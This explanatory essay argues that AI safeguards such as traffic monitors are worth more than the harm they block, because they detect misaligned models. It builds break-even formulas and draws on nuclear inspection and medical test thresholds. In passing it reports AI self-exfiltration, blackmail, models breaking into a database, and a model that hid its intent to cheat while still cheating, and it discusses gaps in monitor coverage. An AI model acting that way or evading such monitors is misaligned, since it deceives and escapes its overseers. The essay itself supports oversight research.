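# The value of AI safeguards as detectors, beyond the harm they block

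## Three things a safeguard can do: block, detect and deter

An AI safeguard is any measure people use to limit or observe what an AI model does. Developers filter a model's inputs and outputs, keep models on isolated machines, have a person or a second system review a model's work, and log how it uses its tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards into techniques for building safer models, techniques for monitoring and controlling models in use, and tools for tracking AI material after its release. The burden is most obvious in the second group, because monitoring and isolation slow work down every day, whether or not the model would ever have done harm.

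A safeguard has definite downsides and uncertain benefits. Many safeguards produce evidence as well as stopping harm. If somebody discovers that a model attempted something its developer had forbidden, the discovery can change what people do next, with that model and with others. Counting only the harm a safeguard would stop leaves out the value of this evidence, and so undervalues some safeguards.

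### The terms

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, a news article on the evidence as of 2025, describes a mild example: an OpenAI model from 2016 that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets for points, without finishing the race. Misalignment this mild is a nuisance and doesn't call for an expensive safeguard. The value of safeguards depends on misalignment serious enough to lead to sabotage or escape.

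*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines sabotage as direct interference with the mechanisms that control a system. A model that switched off its own monitor would meet this definition. In wider use, the word also covers deliberate damage to the developer's work. *Catching AIs red-handed*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses "escape" as shorthand for a range of outcomes that are hard to undo. For example, a model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a machine outside the developer's control, or break into the data centre that runs it.

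A misaligned model is scheming when it deliberately conceals its aims from its overseers. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* describes schemers as egregiously misaligned models that intentionally try to subvert safety measures. Not every misaligned model schemes. The boat-racing model, for example, did not hide its aims, and anyone who watched it play could see the problem.

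Concern about such behaviour now rests partly on observation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation, self-exfiltration (a model copying itself to an outside system) and blackmail among the behaviours researchers have observed in controlled experiments. It treats them as possible early warnings but notes that they appeared under specific circumstances, so they do not show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. People could also lose control of AI in ways other than misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could make people lose control even if no AI system gains it. A safeguard may help against this too, but that benefit needs a separate estimate.

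Credence is the probability a decision-maker assigns to a model being misaligned. Two decision-makers with the same test results can hold very different credences. Transformer cites an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers in which some respondents put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5 percent and others put it above 95 percent. The survey shows how widely informed people can disagree, but it is old and covered AI in general, so it doesn't provide a credence for any particular model.

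The break-even probability is the credence in misalignment at which a safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost. Only people with a higher credence have reason to want the safeguard. For instance, a safeguard that costs 1 percent of the loss it would avert breaks even at a credence of 1 percent. A low break-even probability is useful because people who disagree about misalignment can still agree on the safeguard. A researcher whose credence is 5 percent and one whose credence is 95 percent should both accept a safeguard that breaks even at 1 percent.

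### One monitor, three effects

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI model write and run code on its internal network but forbids it to send files to any machine outside. A monitor checks the outgoing traffic.

In one version, the monitor blocks the transfer by cutting the connection as soon as the model tries to send a file. The value of blocking is the immediate harm it prevents.

Now suppose the monitor only records the transfer in a log, which an engineer reads the next morning. By then the file is gone, but the company has learned something about its model. It can take the model off the network, review the model's earlier work, or warn others who run it. This is detection, and its value depends entirely on what people do afterwards. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the control of AI systems as often working through feedback loops of monitoring and intervention. When valuing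 a safeguard, it helps to consider the two separately, because a company can monitor a model without ever intervening.

Finally, the monitor deters the model when the model has information that the monitor is in place and so never tries to send the file. The monitor then cuts no connection, and the log stays empty.

A good monitor may block, detect and deter at once, in which case blocking is only part of its benefit. Each effect can also occur without the others. A firewall that drops forbidden connections and keeps no record blocks without detecting. Isolation can do the same: a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send the file, and nobody learns whether it would have. Such a measure could contain a badly misaligned model for years without changing the developer's credence that the model is misaligned. The log detects without blocking. A monitor that the company announced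 but never installed might deter without blocking or detecting, for as long as the model's behaviour reflected the announcement.

Deterrence and detection can also work against each other. A monitor that deters well will catch few attempts, and from outside, a deterred model looks the same as one that never intended to try. Deterrence protects the company's files, but it leaves the company knowing less about its model, which may behave differently on another network where it sees no sign of a monitor.

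Another doubt about deterrence is that pressure on a model may change only the traces of its conduct, not the conduct itself. Transformer describes an OpenAI study in which researchers penalised a model for expressing, in its written reasoning, an intention to cheat on a task. The model stopped expressing the intention but kept cheating. A penalty in training differs from a known risk of discovery, but the result is still a reason not to count a fall in visible misbehaviour as deterrence without some independent check. A model is fully deterrable only if its choices depend on the chance of discovery and discovery would set back whatever it is aiming at. Some models may meet those conditions and others may not.

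### Nuclear safeguards as a system of detection

The idea that a safeguard might exist mainly to detect is an old one in nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. The standard text for the resulting agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

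The technical core of the agency's work today is verification. Its inspectors check accounts, take measurements, apply seals and review camera footage. Paragraph 28 does not mention physically stopping anyone. Protecting the material against thieves and terrorists is the job of national systems of "physical protection", which an IAEA booklet (1983) distinguishes from the agency's own safeguards. The word "safeguards" had a wider meaning at first. According to the same booklet, it came into use in 1945 for activities designed to prevent the military use of peaceful nuclear plant, and one early American plan would have put sensitive facilities under international operation.

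The IAEA's glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity", the term used in paragraph 28, as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the physical minimum for a chain reaction. "Timely", in the same paragraph, roughly means detecting a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb, which is how Roberts explains the agency's timeliness goals in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*. The glossary estimates that making finished metal components takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from material still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

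A warning can meet such a deadline and still be of little use. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) pointed out that the agency's detection goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium was one month, well over the 7 to 10 days it allowed for converting the metal. He also argued that even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon. The second objection applies to AI almost unchanged. Whether a warning is timely depends on how long its recipients need to act as well as on how fast the violator can move, and a model can copy a file in seconds.

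The agency also has little control over the response. According to a second booklet (IAEA, 1985), the agency's head reports a suspected violation to its Board of Governors. If the board finds a case to answer, it informs the member states and the United Nations, who decide what to do. This may limit deterrence because, according to the 1983 booklet, detection might pose no meaningful risk to a state that does not expect effective sanctions to follow. Roberts also finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time. The example of nuclear safeguards therefore shows that a serious institution can define its purpose as detection, but not that detection is enough.

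Some of the agency's practices are still worth borrowing. It plans for both missed detections and false alarms. In 1985, the IAEA planned its accounting of nuclear material around a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false-alarm probability below 5 percent, and it relied on follow-up investigation to bring the final false-alarm rate far lower. It also inspects states it has no particular reason to suspect. The booklet's general working hypothesis is that every country poses a low but non-zero risk of diversion. The booklet compares this with airport security, where staff treat every bag as one that might contain a prohibited item without accusing any passenger. Similarly, a developer that thinks misalignment is unlikely can run a monitor without first deciding that its model has done anything wrong.

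Deterrence is harder to carry over from nuclear safeguards to AI. According to the IAEA's glossary, deterrence is essentially non-quantifiable, though it is expected to grow with the agency's ability to detect. If the deterrent effect on governments can't be quantified, even though outsiders at least partly understand their fears and interests, any number for the effect on AI models would be little better than a guess. It is therefore better to estimate a safeguard's value by quantifying blocking and detection first.

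The comparison has other limits. Nuclear material is unusually easy to detect and measure, which the 1983 booklet gives as one reason it came under international safeguards. AI has no agreed counterpart to 8 kg of plutonium, and the *Singapore Consensus* still lists the design of workable red lines among its research priorities. States also make a binding commitment when they enter into safeguards agreements, and the IAEA's *Bulletin* records a complaint that the emphasis on detection and deterrence had diminished the importance of that commitment. Developers have no comparably binding commitment from a model, so they have to rely more on detection.

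### What the evidence is worth, and to whom

Researchers at Redwood Research argued in 2024 that catching an AI model trying to escape should itself count as a success. A prevention-only model, meaning a calculation that credits a safeguard only with the harm it blocks, does not count this success. Under that calculation, the company's log would have zero value, however likely the AI was to be misaligned. People who run ordinary computer systems rightly keep logs anyway.

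It would be just as wrong to credit every catch with the whole loss that a misaligned model might later have caused, because a catch averts none of that loss if everyone explains it away. The question is how much the evidence lowers the credence at which a safeguard is worth imposing. The reduction may be large for some safeguards and close to zero for others.

The developer has to answer first, since it pays for the safeguard and usually decides whether to have one. It knows the model best, but it may also have the most to lose from acting on what it finds. An outside assessor tests models or checks safety claims without owning the model. It has to judge whether the safeguards in place are adequate, including whether anyone would act on an alarm. A regulator has to decide whether to require a safeguard of every developer, including those that would ignore the evidence, and has to count losses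 to the public that a developer may not. These parties could agree on the arithmetic and still reach different answers. They will often start from different information, too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

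## Calculating the break-even probability with and without detection

Developers, assessors and regulators can use the same calculation, with their own numbers, to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the losses they expect it to prevent. For example, the company that runs an AI model on its internal network has to decide whether a monitor on outgoing traffic is worth having.

### Counting only the harm blocked

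The monitor costs C whether or not the model is misaligned. If the model is misaligned, running it without a monitor leads to an expected loss L, which is an average because the model might never find an opening to do harm. The monitor's blocking rate, b, is the share of this loss it prevents. Blocking is therefore worth b·L if the model is misaligned and nothing if it is not.

The company doesn't know which is true. It has a credence p that the model is misaligned, so the expected benefit of blocking is p·b·L, and it should install the monitor when

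p·b·L > C

Dividing both sides by b·L gives the break-even probability in the prevention-only model:

break-even = C / (b·L)

Suppose the monitor costs 1 unit, the expected loss is 100 units and the monitor prevents half of that loss. The break-even probability is then 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. All figures in this running example are invented for illustration. The unit is arbitrary, as long as every cost and loss uses the same one.

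The less harm a safeguard blocks, the higher its break-even probability. A monitor that prevented only 1 percent of the loss would break even at a 100 percent credence in misalignment, so it would not be worth paying for to anyone less than certain of misalignment.

### Adding the response to an alarm

Detection adds five quantities to the calculation. The detection rate d is how much the monitor raises the chance that the company catches a misaligned model. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that the monitor raises an alarm about a model that is not misaligned. The response probability r is the chance that someone who can act on an alarm does so. A response, such as taking the model off the network, costs K whether or not the model is misaligned. If the model is misaligned, the response also averts later losses of G.

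There are two ways to end up responding. With probability p·d·r, the model is misaligned, the monitor catches it and someone acts, for a net gain of G−K. With probability (1−p)·f·r, the model is fine, the monitor raises an alarm anyway and someone acts, which wastes K. The detection term is the sum of the two:

p·d·r·(G−K) − (1−p)·f·r·K

The company should now install the monitor when blocking and detection together are worth more than the cost:

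p·b·L + p·d·r·(G−K) − (1−p)·f·r·K > C

To find the new break-even, replace the inequality with an equals sign and collect everything that multiplies p on one side. This leaves p·[b·L + d·r·(G−K) + f·r·K] = C + f·r·K, and so

break-even = (C + f·r·K) / (b·L + d·r·(G−K) + f·r·K)

The expected cost of responding to false alarms, f·r·K, appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator adds it to the cost of the monitor as if every model could set off a false alarm. The denominator corrects for the misaligned models, whose alarms are not false. If d or r is zero and there are no false alarms, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

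| Quantity | Symbol | Value (invented for illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard cost | C | 1 |
| Loss | L | 100 |
| Blocking rate | b | 0.5 |
| Detection rate | d | 0.4 |
| False-alarm rate | f | 0.001 |
| Response probability | r | 0.5 |
| Response benefit | G | 300 |
| Response cost | K | 20 |

With these values, the top of the fraction is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and the bottom is 50 + 56 + 0.01 = 106.01. The break-even falls from 2 percent to about 0.95 percent, so an engineer whose credence is 1.5 percent would reject the monitor if the calculation counted only prevention, but accept it when detection is included. At the new break-even, blocking contributes about 0.48 units, responses to true alarms add 0.53, and false alarms subtract 0.01, for a total equal to the cost of 1. A monitor that blocked nothing would break even at 1.8 percent.

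The low break-even probability depends on a large G, which is easy to overestimate. G has to exclude any loss already counted in L. If the monitor blocks a theft on Monday and the company takes the model offline on Tuesday, the company can't count Monday's theft again as a loss prevented by taking the model offline. G should also exclude losses the company would have averted anyway, for example because it planned to retire the model the following week.

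The formula also uses a single r for true and false alarms, which assumes that responders cannot tell them apart. If a quick investigation clears most innocent models before anyone does anything expensive, the formula overstates the cost of false alarms. The investigation also has a cost, but it may be far below K.

### When an alarm can lower the break-even

A monitor that sometimes catches misaligned models has a lower break-even only if the detection term is positive at the old break-even, C/(b·L). At that credence, the value of blocking equals the monitor's cost, so the net benefit equals the detection term. If that term is positive, the net benefit must reach zero at a lower credence, because it increases with p (assuming G is larger than K). That lower credence is the new break-even.

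The detection term is positive when p·d·r·(G−K) is larger than (1−p)·f·r·K. The response probability r is on both sides and cancels. Rearranging what is left gives

[p/(1−p)] × [d/f] > K/(G−K)

The left side is the odds that the model is misaligned after an alarm. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, gives the rule for updating them: the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood ratio is d/f, the number of times more probable an alarm is if the model is misaligned than if it isn't. (This treats d as the monitor's whole chance of raising an alarm about a misaligned model, which is right if no other safeguard would have caught it.)

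The right side is the odds above which a response is worthwhile. If the company's credence after the alarm is q, a response averts q·G in expectation and costs K, so it is worthwhile when q is above K/G. This probability is the action threshold, and in the running example it is 20/300, or 6.7 percent. Expressed as odds, the threshold is K/(G−K).

Detection lowers the break-even probability only if the odds of misalignment after an alarm would be high enough to justify a response. Otherwise, a sensible company would conclude that the model is still probably fine and carry on. The alarm should then change no decision, so it has no value and the break-even stays the same. The break-even could even rise if the company had a rule requiring it to respond to every alarm, because it would spend resources on responses it had no good reason to make.

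In the base case, the condition holds easily. If 2 percent of 1,000 models are misaligned, the monitor catches 8 of those 20 and raises about one false alarm among the other 980. Roughly eight in nine alarms are real, so an alarm raises the credence that a model is misaligned from 2 percent to 89 percent, far above the action threshold of 6.7 percent. If the monitor instead falsely flagged a fifth of the aligned models, it would raise 196 false alarms along with the same 8 true ones, and an alarm would raise the credence to just below 4 percent. Responding would then be a mistake, even though the monitor would still catch two in five misaligned models.

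Because r cancels, a low response probability shrinks the value of detection but can't by itself make it negative. Halving r halves the detection term at every credence, and if nobody ever responds, the calculation reduces to the prevention-only model.

### What information is worth

The detection term is an example of the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after seeing evidence instead of before. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how to calculate it for business problems, such as whether to pay for a sample before deciding. They distinguished the value of perfect information, the value of the imperfect information a sample provides, and the net gain after paying for the sample.

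All three can be calculated for a monitor that blocks nothing and whose alarms the company always acts on (b = 0 and r = 1, with the other illustrative values unchanged). At a credence of 2 percent, perfect information would be worth 0.02 × 280, or 5.6 units, because the company could respond to a misaligned model and leave a well-behaved one alone. The monitor misses most misaligned models, so its information is worth only 2.2 units. Subtracting the monitor's cost of 1 gives a net gain of 1.2.

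The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of a pure detector. At a credence of 0.1 percent, even certainty about the model would be worth only 0.28 units, so the company can turn down any pure detector that costs 1 unit, regardless of its accuracy.

The value depends on the decision as well as on the evidence. Ronald Howard, an engineer, made this point in a 1966 paper on information value theory, which he contrasted with Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's theory measures information by how probable a message is, so two equally improbable messages contain the same amount of information even if one would save a company and the other would affect no one. An AI monitor that produced thousands of surprising log entries would be worth nothing if none of them were relevant to deciding what to do with the model.

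The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free evidence cannot have negative value for a rational person choosing alone. Skyrms restates the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who chooses before seeing a test's result has to pick one act for every possible result, while someone who waits can pick the best act for each. Waiting can do no worse, because the person could still choose the same act whatever the result, and it does better if some result would change the choice.

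At a credence of 2 percent, responding rather than not responding is worth +2.2 in the cases where the same monitor raises an alarm and −16.2 in the cases where it doesn't. If the company has to choose in advance, responding is worth −14 overall, so it does nothing and gets 0. If it can wait for the monitor, it responds only when there is an alarm and gets +2.2. The theorem follows because choosing the best action separately for each case always gives a total at least as large as choosing one action for all cases.

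Others reached this result before Good. Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a 1931 paper by Hosiasson that later writers had neglected.

The theorem rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out, and several are doubtful for AI safeguards:

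- The evidence is free. A monitor isn't, which is why C is in the formula.
- Looking does not change the thing observed. Skyrms's example of a violation is a comedy sketch in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. A monitor that deters a model also changes what there is to see, though this may be welcome.
- The chooser expects to update on the result correctly and then to take the best act. A company that suspects it will explain an alarm away does not meet this condition, and the response probability r is a rough correction for it.

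The theorem also concerns one person, and evidence can do harm when other people react to it.

Uncertain evidence is less of a problem than vague credences. A company can update on an alarm that might be false, because the alarm itself is a definite event. Even when the observation is unclear, as when an engineer half-recognises a suspicious pattern in a log, free information still has no negative value, as Graves proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. But according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's result does not extend to people with imprecise credences, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone who can only put the chance of misalignment somewhere between 1 and 20 percent is in this position. One practical workaround is to run the calculation at both ends of the range and see whether the answer changes.

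### Do nothing, watch, or respond at once

The calculation so far has compared having a monitor with not having one. A company worried about its model can also respond without waiting for an alarm. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to send a patient home, order a test or start treatment immediately, and medical researchers have analyzed this choice thoroughly.

Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two threshold probabilities of disease that divide these options. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

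A doctor with no test available would be indifferent between treating and not treating at a probability between the two. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives this probability as the cost of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that cost and the net benefit of treating a sick one. For safeguards, the cost is K and the net benefit is G−K, so the formula becomes K/G, the action threshold from before.

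Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* gives the example of a clot-dissolving drug that kills 1 percent of the patients who receive it without having a heart attack, and lowers the death rate by 3 percentage points, after side effects, among those who are having one. The treatment threshold is 1/(1+3), so a doctor considering only short-term deaths should give the drug once the probability of a heart attack passes 25 percent. For a safe antibiotic against a possibly life-threatening infection, the threshold may be low enough to treat at about 30 percent. Before removing a lung for suspected cancer, doctors might want to be more than 95 percent sure. AI developers have a similar range of responses. Revoking a model's network access for an afternoon has a low K and should need little evidence, while withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses depend on should need much more,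 unless G is correspondingly large.

We can apply the two medical thresholds to the earlier example of a monitor that blocks nothing and whose alarms the company always acts on. Doing nothing is the baseline, worth 0. Responding at once is worth p·G − K, because it averts G if the model is misaligned and costs K either way. Watching, and responding only if the monitor raises an alarm, is worth p·d·(G−K) − (1−p)·f·K − C.

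Watching beats doing nothing when p is above

(C + f·K) / (d·(G−K) + f·K)

This is the earlier break-even formula with b = 0 and r = 1. Responding at once beats watching when p is above

((1−f)·K − C) / ((1−d)·(G−K) + (1−f)·K)

The numerator is what the company saves by monitoring when the model is well behaved. It nearly always avoids an unnecessary response, but it pays for the monitor. The denominator is that saving plus what the company loses by monitoring when the model is misaligned, because the monitor misses a share 1−d of misaligned models.

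With the illustrative numbers, the lower threshold is 1.02/112.02, or about 0.9 percent, and the upper one is 18.98/187.98, or about 10.1 percent. The table gives the expected value of each option in the same invented units.

| Credence in misalignment | Do nothing | Watch and respond to an alarm | Respond at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | −0.9 | −19.7 |
| 0.9% | 0 | 0.0 | −17.3 |
| 2% | 0 | 1.2 | −14.0 |
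| 6.7% | 0 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| 10.1% | 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 20% | 0 | 21.4 | 40.0 |

The upper threshold is easy to forget in arguments about AI safety. Greater worry about a model strengthens the case for monitoring it, but only up to a point. At a credence of 20 percent, the company in this example should take the model off the network, and monitoring it first would be a costly delay. Monitoring is the right choice for people who are worried enough to pay for evidence but not worried enough to act without it.

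The real upper threshold may be even lower, because the calculation assumes that responding to an alarm averts as much harm as responding immediately. In practice, the harm may occur before the alarm, or before anyone reads it.

The upper threshold applies only to people who can order the response. An engineer whose credence is 20 percent may have no power to take the model offline, and may need an alarm to persuade the people who do. For this engineer, the monitor keeps its value at credences well above 10 percent.

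The detection term in the break-even formula overstates the monitor's value once the credence passes K/G. The term compares responding to an alarm with doing nothing, but above K/G the company should respond even without a monitor. The formula is therefore safe to use when the break-evens it compares are below K/G. In the base case they are 0.95 percent and 2 percent, well under the K/G of 6.7 percent.

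### Where evidence is worth most

In the table, the advantage of watching over the better of the two alternatives is largest at the action threshold, K/G, which is 6.7 percent. Below the threshold, the company would do nothing without a monitor, so the monitor is valuable because an alarm would make the company respond. This value rises with credence because a true alarm becomes more likely. Above the threshold, the company would respond without a monitor, so the monitor is valuable because the company might hold off if there is no alarm. As credence rises further, holding off is more likely to be a mistake, so the value of watching falls. At the threshold, the evidence is worth about 7.4 units before subtracting the cost of the monitor.

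At a credence of 8 percent, for example, a company without a monitor should respond at once. If it has a monitor that stays silent, its credence falls to about 5 percent, which is below the action threshold, so it can leave the model running. At 15 percent, silence lowers the credence only to 9.6 percent, and the company should still respond. Above about 10.6 percent, the monitor's information is worth nothing because the company should respond whether or not there is an alarm. Below about 0.02 percent, it is also worth nothing, because even an alarm would leave the credence under the action threshold. Between 0.02 and 0.9 percent, the information has some value, but less than the one unit it costs.

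A medical test may not affect treatment when a disease is already very likely or very unlikely. The Use of Diagnostic Tests describes patients with typical angina, a pattern of chest pain closely linked to exertion. About 90 percent of them have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that probability to 98 percent, and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most doctors would start treatment even at 76 percent, so the test wouldn't change their decision. In people without symptoms, the probability may be below 0.1 percent before the test and still below 1 percent after a positive result, which is too low to justify treatment. The primer's rule is to test only if the result could move the probability across the treatment threshold.

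This affects who should want a detector. People with very different credences in misalignment can agree on a safeguard that blocks, because someone certain of misalignment values blocking most. They are less likely to agree on detection, because people with a credence of 95 percent may object to paying for a monitor when they think they have already seen enough to act. They then disagree with someone at 5 percent about whether to respond now, and how much they value the monitor depends on whether the response they want is available.

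A company can use the same reasoning to decide how sensitive to make its alarm. A monitor usually produces something like a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misaligned models but also produces more false alarms. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the best cutoff for a medical test, and by the same rule the company should raise an alarm about any behaviour with a likelihood ratio above [(1−p)/p] × [K/(G−K)]. At a credence of 2 percent this is 49/14, or 3.5, so behaviour more than 3.5 times as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one would be enough to justify a response.

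That is a surprisingly low bar. The base-case monitor's alarms have an average likelihood ratio of 400, so a company with these costs might gain by making the monitor more sensitive, if it can pick up weaker signs at all. The rule leaves out how false alarms affect the people who receive them. If they get dozens of false alarms and stop taking alarms seriously, r falls for the true ones too, which would be a reason to set the bar higher.

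These calculations assume that the company can estimate d and f. Such estimates are unstable even in medicine, where researchers can test thousands of patients and later establish who was ill. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of computed tomography for detecting whether lung cancer has spread to the middle of the chest. The likelihood ratio of an abnormal scan ranged from 0.5, which would make an abnormal scan evidence against spread, to 37. Mandell warns that such calculations are difficult to use outside well-defined and well-studied clinical situations because the inputs are often known so imprecisely. AI misalignment is neither well defined nor well studied. A company can still use the thresholds to find out which inputs a decision depends on, but it should not treat them as precise.

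### Models of delegating to an AI

Economists and philosophers have recently studied the related question of how much to let an AI decide when nobody knows whether its aims match its user's. Their models include misalignment, uncertainty about it and measures to limit the damage, so one might expect them to include the detection term too.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a designer who decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer can let an AI with richer data choose the patients. An aligned AI chooses the patients who benefit most, while a misaligned one does as much damage as it can. As safeguards, the designer can fix how many patients the AI may treat and restrict how informative its data can be.

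In one of their examples, the treatment would work for 4 patients in 9. Suppose the AI has unrestricted data and must treat exactly 4/9 of the patients. In the best case, it treats everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. In the worst case, it treats only people for whom the treatment fails, for a payoff of −4/9. The gain and loss are equal, so delegating beats treating nobody only if the designer puts less than half the weight on the worst case. Suppose instead that the designer restricts the data so that the treatment works for at least a third of any group the AI could pick out, and lets the AI treat only a sixth of the patients. The best payoff falls to 1/6, but the worst is only −1/18. Delegating then beats treating nobody if the weight on the worst case is below three quarters.

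The comparison resembles the prevention-only calculation. A safeguard gives up the benefit an aligned AI could have provided with better data, and it limits what a misaligned AI can do. The weight on the worst case plays a similar role to the credence p, but it isn't a probability. It measures the designer's caution about a hostile AI and an unfavourable world together, and we cannot derive a break-even credence from it.

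Both safeguards work only by blocking. Fudenberg and Liang contrast their approach with research on screening and overseeing AI, and note that their designer "does not try to infer or correct the AI's objective". Detection has only a background role in the 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, where the AI reports how patient characteristics relate to the success of treatment. A misaligned AI keeps its report within the range the designer considers possible to avoid detection. This is deterrence without detection, in the previous section's terms, because the threat of discovery limits what the AI reports, but the designer never catches it and so never gets to respond.

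The designer in their model chooses only once, which removes most of the reason to learn about the AI. The 2026 version suggests a repeated version as future work, in which the designer observes outcomes and updates beliefs about alignment. Early delegation would then produce information, but at the risk of early harm. The designer could stop delegating after a bad sign, which would add something close to the detection term.

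In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI is aligned enough to delegate to. They weigh its alignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the range of decisions open to it. Their main result is that someone willing to delegate any decision whatsoever needs the AI to be almost perfectly aligned, while someone delegating only a particular kind of decision can accept considerable misalignment if the AI is accurate enough or has better options.

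One example isolates the effect of reach. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, values and decision rule, and each chooses whether to open boxes containing gains or losses. Alice can open three boxes, and Bob can open those three plus two more that contain only gains. On a scale where lower is better, Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should let him choose. Because of this gap, Bob could charge a fee and she should still accept, even though the fee makes him slightly misaligned with her.

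Herrmann and colleagues' framework is relevant to the loss L and to what a company gives up by not using a model at all. It doesn't include a safeguard that produces evidence during use. It covers learning only in an extension, where a person delegates repeatedly and learns from the results which choice works better. Herrmann and colleagues caution that this trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

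A third model, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), comes closer to measuring the value of knowledge about the AI. In it, a designer commits to a policy of permissions for an AI whose capability and preferences are unknown. One application examines a trade-off between the AI's expected alignment and the designer's uncertainty about its bias. A designer might therefore have reason to prefer an AI that is easier to understand over one that is better aligned on average. The model treats knowledge of the AI's aims as valuable in its own right, but this knowledge depends on the AI and the designer's initial beliefs, whereas a monitor produces evidence while the AI is running.

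Adding a detection term to these models would probably make delegation more attractive, because the worst case is shorter for a designer who can withdraw an AI's permissions after an alarm than for one who must commit permanently. Detection would also ease the problem Herrmann and colleagues raise about high stakes. Learning from outcomes requires waiting for a loss, which is unacceptable if the loss is large enough, but a monitor can sometimes provide evidence from a failed attempt to cause harm.

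## Estimating how often misbehaviour is caught, and what silence shows

The break-even formula uses a detection rate (d) and a false-alarm rate (f), and a company has to estimate both before its monitor has caught anything. Several easy mistakes make d look higher, or f lower, than it is. Once the monitor is running, the company also has to interpret long stretches in which nothing happens.

### Subtracting what others would have found

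The detection rate d counts only the catches that the monitor adds. Suppose the monitor would flag 50 of every 100 misaligned models, but a user, a victim or another monitor would have noticed 10 of those 50 anyway. Then d is 0.4. (Unsourced figures in this section are invented for illustration.) In July 2026, as Transformer reported, OpenAI's models broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. An OpenAI monitor that raised the alarm only after that disclosure would have added nothing to d.

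The likelihood ratio of an alarm uses the monitor's full chance of catching misbehaviour, without the subtraction. Here the ratio would be 0.5/0.001, or 500, even though d is 0.4.

Monitors also overlap in what they catch. If one monitor already catches half of all misaligned models, a second that would catch 40 percent by itself adds only 20 percentage points, assuming the two miss models independently. If both check the same logs for the same signs, the second may add almost nothing. A weaker monitor that checks different logs or signs can add more. One that caught only 25 percent of misaligned models, all missed by the first, would add 25 points.

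Timing complicates the subtraction. If a monitor catches misbehaviour on Monday that a victim would have reported on Friday, the early catch prevents only the losses from those four days, so it should not be credited with the full response benefit G.

### Measuring the two rates

A company can estimate how well a monitor recognises misbehaviour by staging forbidden acts and counting how many it flags. OpenAI has stress-tested its monitors with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi.

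The company can estimate false alarms by running the monitor on work that its staff have already checked. If the monitor raises no alarms in 1,000 harmless sessions, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.3 percent per session, because a monitor with that rate would raise none about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 sessions without an alarm.

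Staged attempts measure only part of d. A real catch also requires the misaligned model to attempt something, and to do so somewhere the monitors cover. If there is an 80 percent chance that it makes an attempt, the monitors cover 70 percent of the places where it might, and they flag 70 percent of attempts in the places they cover, the chance of a catch is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 percent. Using the staged result alone would give 70 percent. Somebody also has to read the alarm, and the company can count that step in either d or the response probability r, but not both.

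Coverage may be the weakest of these factors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, also names gaps in a company's own monitoring as a source of risk. A developer could detect misbehaviour well in its public products but almost never in models still in training.

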